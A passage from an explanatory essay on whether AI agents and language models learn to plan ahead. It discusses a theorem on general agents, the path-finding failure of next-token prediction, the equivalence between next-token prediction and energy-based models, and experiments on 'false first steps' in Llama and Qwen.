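The theorem also may not apply to agents with a single long-range goal. Its proof requires a set of bets like those about the bridge, though not every possible goal. AlphaStar only tries to win at StarCraft, and is never asked to bring about the same situation ten times and bet on the outcomes. A ten-minute horizon doesn't make up for that lack of variety, so the theorem doesn't cover AlphaStar's results or those of the chess network.

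The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.003, three times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a rare event, such as a flooded street, as impossible.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between two options gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing from its choices. He also showed that bets between two sequences are enough, so the theorem requires a much smaller range of goals.

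His extension to worlds that the agent can't fully see covers even an agent that sees nothing, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. After placing its bet, such an agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, since it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that adding a time penalty might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know the underlying world. StarCraft players and drivers see only part of the scene and have to act quickly, so it is unclear how much of the theorem would hold for them.

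### How next-token training can miss the first step

Language models take instructions for many different goals, so they resemble Richens and colleagues' general agents more than AlphaStar does. But most of their training is predicting the next token, and researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model to plan.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which next-token prediction fails. On a map, five paths lead away from a starting point, and each passes through three places. The first path goes through A1, A2 and A3, the second through B1, B2 and B3, and so on up to E3. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start and a goal. If the goal is C3, it has to write the route C1, C2, C3. The real labels are random numbers, so they don't show which places belong together.

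A person can solve this by working backwards from the goal. C3 connects to C2, and C2 connects to C1. So the first step is C1, and after that there are no more choices to make.

Because the model always trains on the correct beginning of the route, it can already see C1 when it has to predict C2. It only has to find the connection that starts at C1 and copy the other end, and it can predict C3 the same way. The model soon learns this shortcut and predicts every place after the first perfectly, so it can no longer learn from those places how a whole path fits together. It could still learn to trace the path back from the goal, but only from the first step, and learning the entire procedure from that one token is very hard.

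The trained model therefore guesses the first step. With five paths, it is right one time in five, and otherwise it follows the wrong path to the end without further mistakes. Scoring each token separately would hide most of the problem, because a model that finds the whole route only 20 percent of the time can still get most places right. When it is given the correct earlier places before each prediction, it gets (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 73 percent, of them right with three places on each path, and it would get 91 percent with nine.

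One remedy is to have the model write the route backwards from the goal. Each step is then an easy lookup, and the model learns the task. A model that reasons in writing could do the same in its reasoning before it answers. Another remedy is to hide the correct beginning of the route during training, so the model has to predict the whole route from the map alone and can't use the shortcut. This worked in some of Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests but not all.

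The task doesn't require the model to weigh several good plans, and a short program could solve it. But it shows how training can fail to produce even simple lookahead when most of the answer is predictable without it. Something similar could happen when a model learns from finished programs, where the choice of data structure is hard to predict but many of the later lines are easy to predict once that choice is known.

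### What a perfect predictor would know

*Autoregressive Language Models Are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Mathieu Blondel and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that training a model to predict the next token also trains it to plan the sequence. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) describes Blondel's result as a theoretical equivalence between predicting one token at a time and modelling whole sequences with an energy-based model. Such a model gives each complete sequence a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

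A perfect next-token predictor takes every possible ending into account when it predicts the first word. Suppose a question has three possible answers. One begins with "Yes" and has a probability of 0.4, and two begin with "No" and have probabilities of 0.3 each. The predictor gives "No" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, although the single most likely answer begins with "Yes". Calculating that number from scratch requires considering every complete answer and adding up the probabilities of those that begin with "No".

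On the map with five paths, only one complete route is correct, so a perfect predictor would give C1 a probability of 1 at the first step. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because their models were far from perfect predictors. The equivalence describes the best possible result of training, which their experiment shows training may not reach.

The equivalence also doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. It might consider possible endings in its activations, or have stored the totals, as the chess network stored Stockfish's evaluations. A model trained only on existing text also weights the endings by how likely they are, not by how good they are, so it doesn't quite meet Carlsmith's condition (b). Reinforcement learning can bring it closer by making rewarded answers more likely.

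### False first steps

Yan and colleagues ask why language models seem to plan only a short way ahead if their training teaches them to model whole sequences. They suggest that the cause is a mismatch between text written by people and the text that a model itself tends to produce. A prompt from a person is slightly unfamiliar, so the model is less certain which answers would suit it. In their account, the probability of a planned answer s, given a prompt I, is

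P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

where P(s) is the model's general expectation about answers of that kind and P(I | s) measures how well the answer fits the prompt. When the fit is uncertain, the general expectation has more influence, and the model may start in the wrong direction. As it writes, more of the context becomes its own text, the uncertainty falls, and the plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for. The early activations then no longer predict the later words well, which makes the model look short-sighted.

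They tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first experiment, the models wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, starting from 69 different numbers. The researchers then used the models' activations to predict later guesses. Predictions were much weaker for guesses further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

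This fits their account, but the models may have just been repeating themselves, which can happen when a model always writes the most probable next token, as these did. If a list keeps cycling through the same few heights, the current position in the cycle predicts the next guesses even if the model has no plan, much as the habit robot's position at the depot gate predicts its later turn. The researchers also had only 69 lists and thousands of activations to fit at each position, so a close fit could be partly due to chance.

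In the second experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers scattered around an average and had to continue the list. Llama tended to start too low. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged −1.91, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When the researchers replaced the original numbers with 64 that Llama had written, its first number averaged 9.39. Yan and colleagues had predicted this, but the other results are mixed. With a true average of −30, Llama started further from the average after its own numbers than after the original ones, and Qwen showed no statistically significant difference at any of the seven averages.

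Starting a list of random numbers too low is also a much milder error than taking a wrong first turn on a map, because the model can correct the list with the next number, but the wrong turn ruins the route. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested ordinary text, where an early sentence may commit a model to an argument it can't finish. Their explanation also doesn't cover the path-finding failure, because Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their models on the same kind of maps used in training, so there was no unfamiliar prompt to mislead them.
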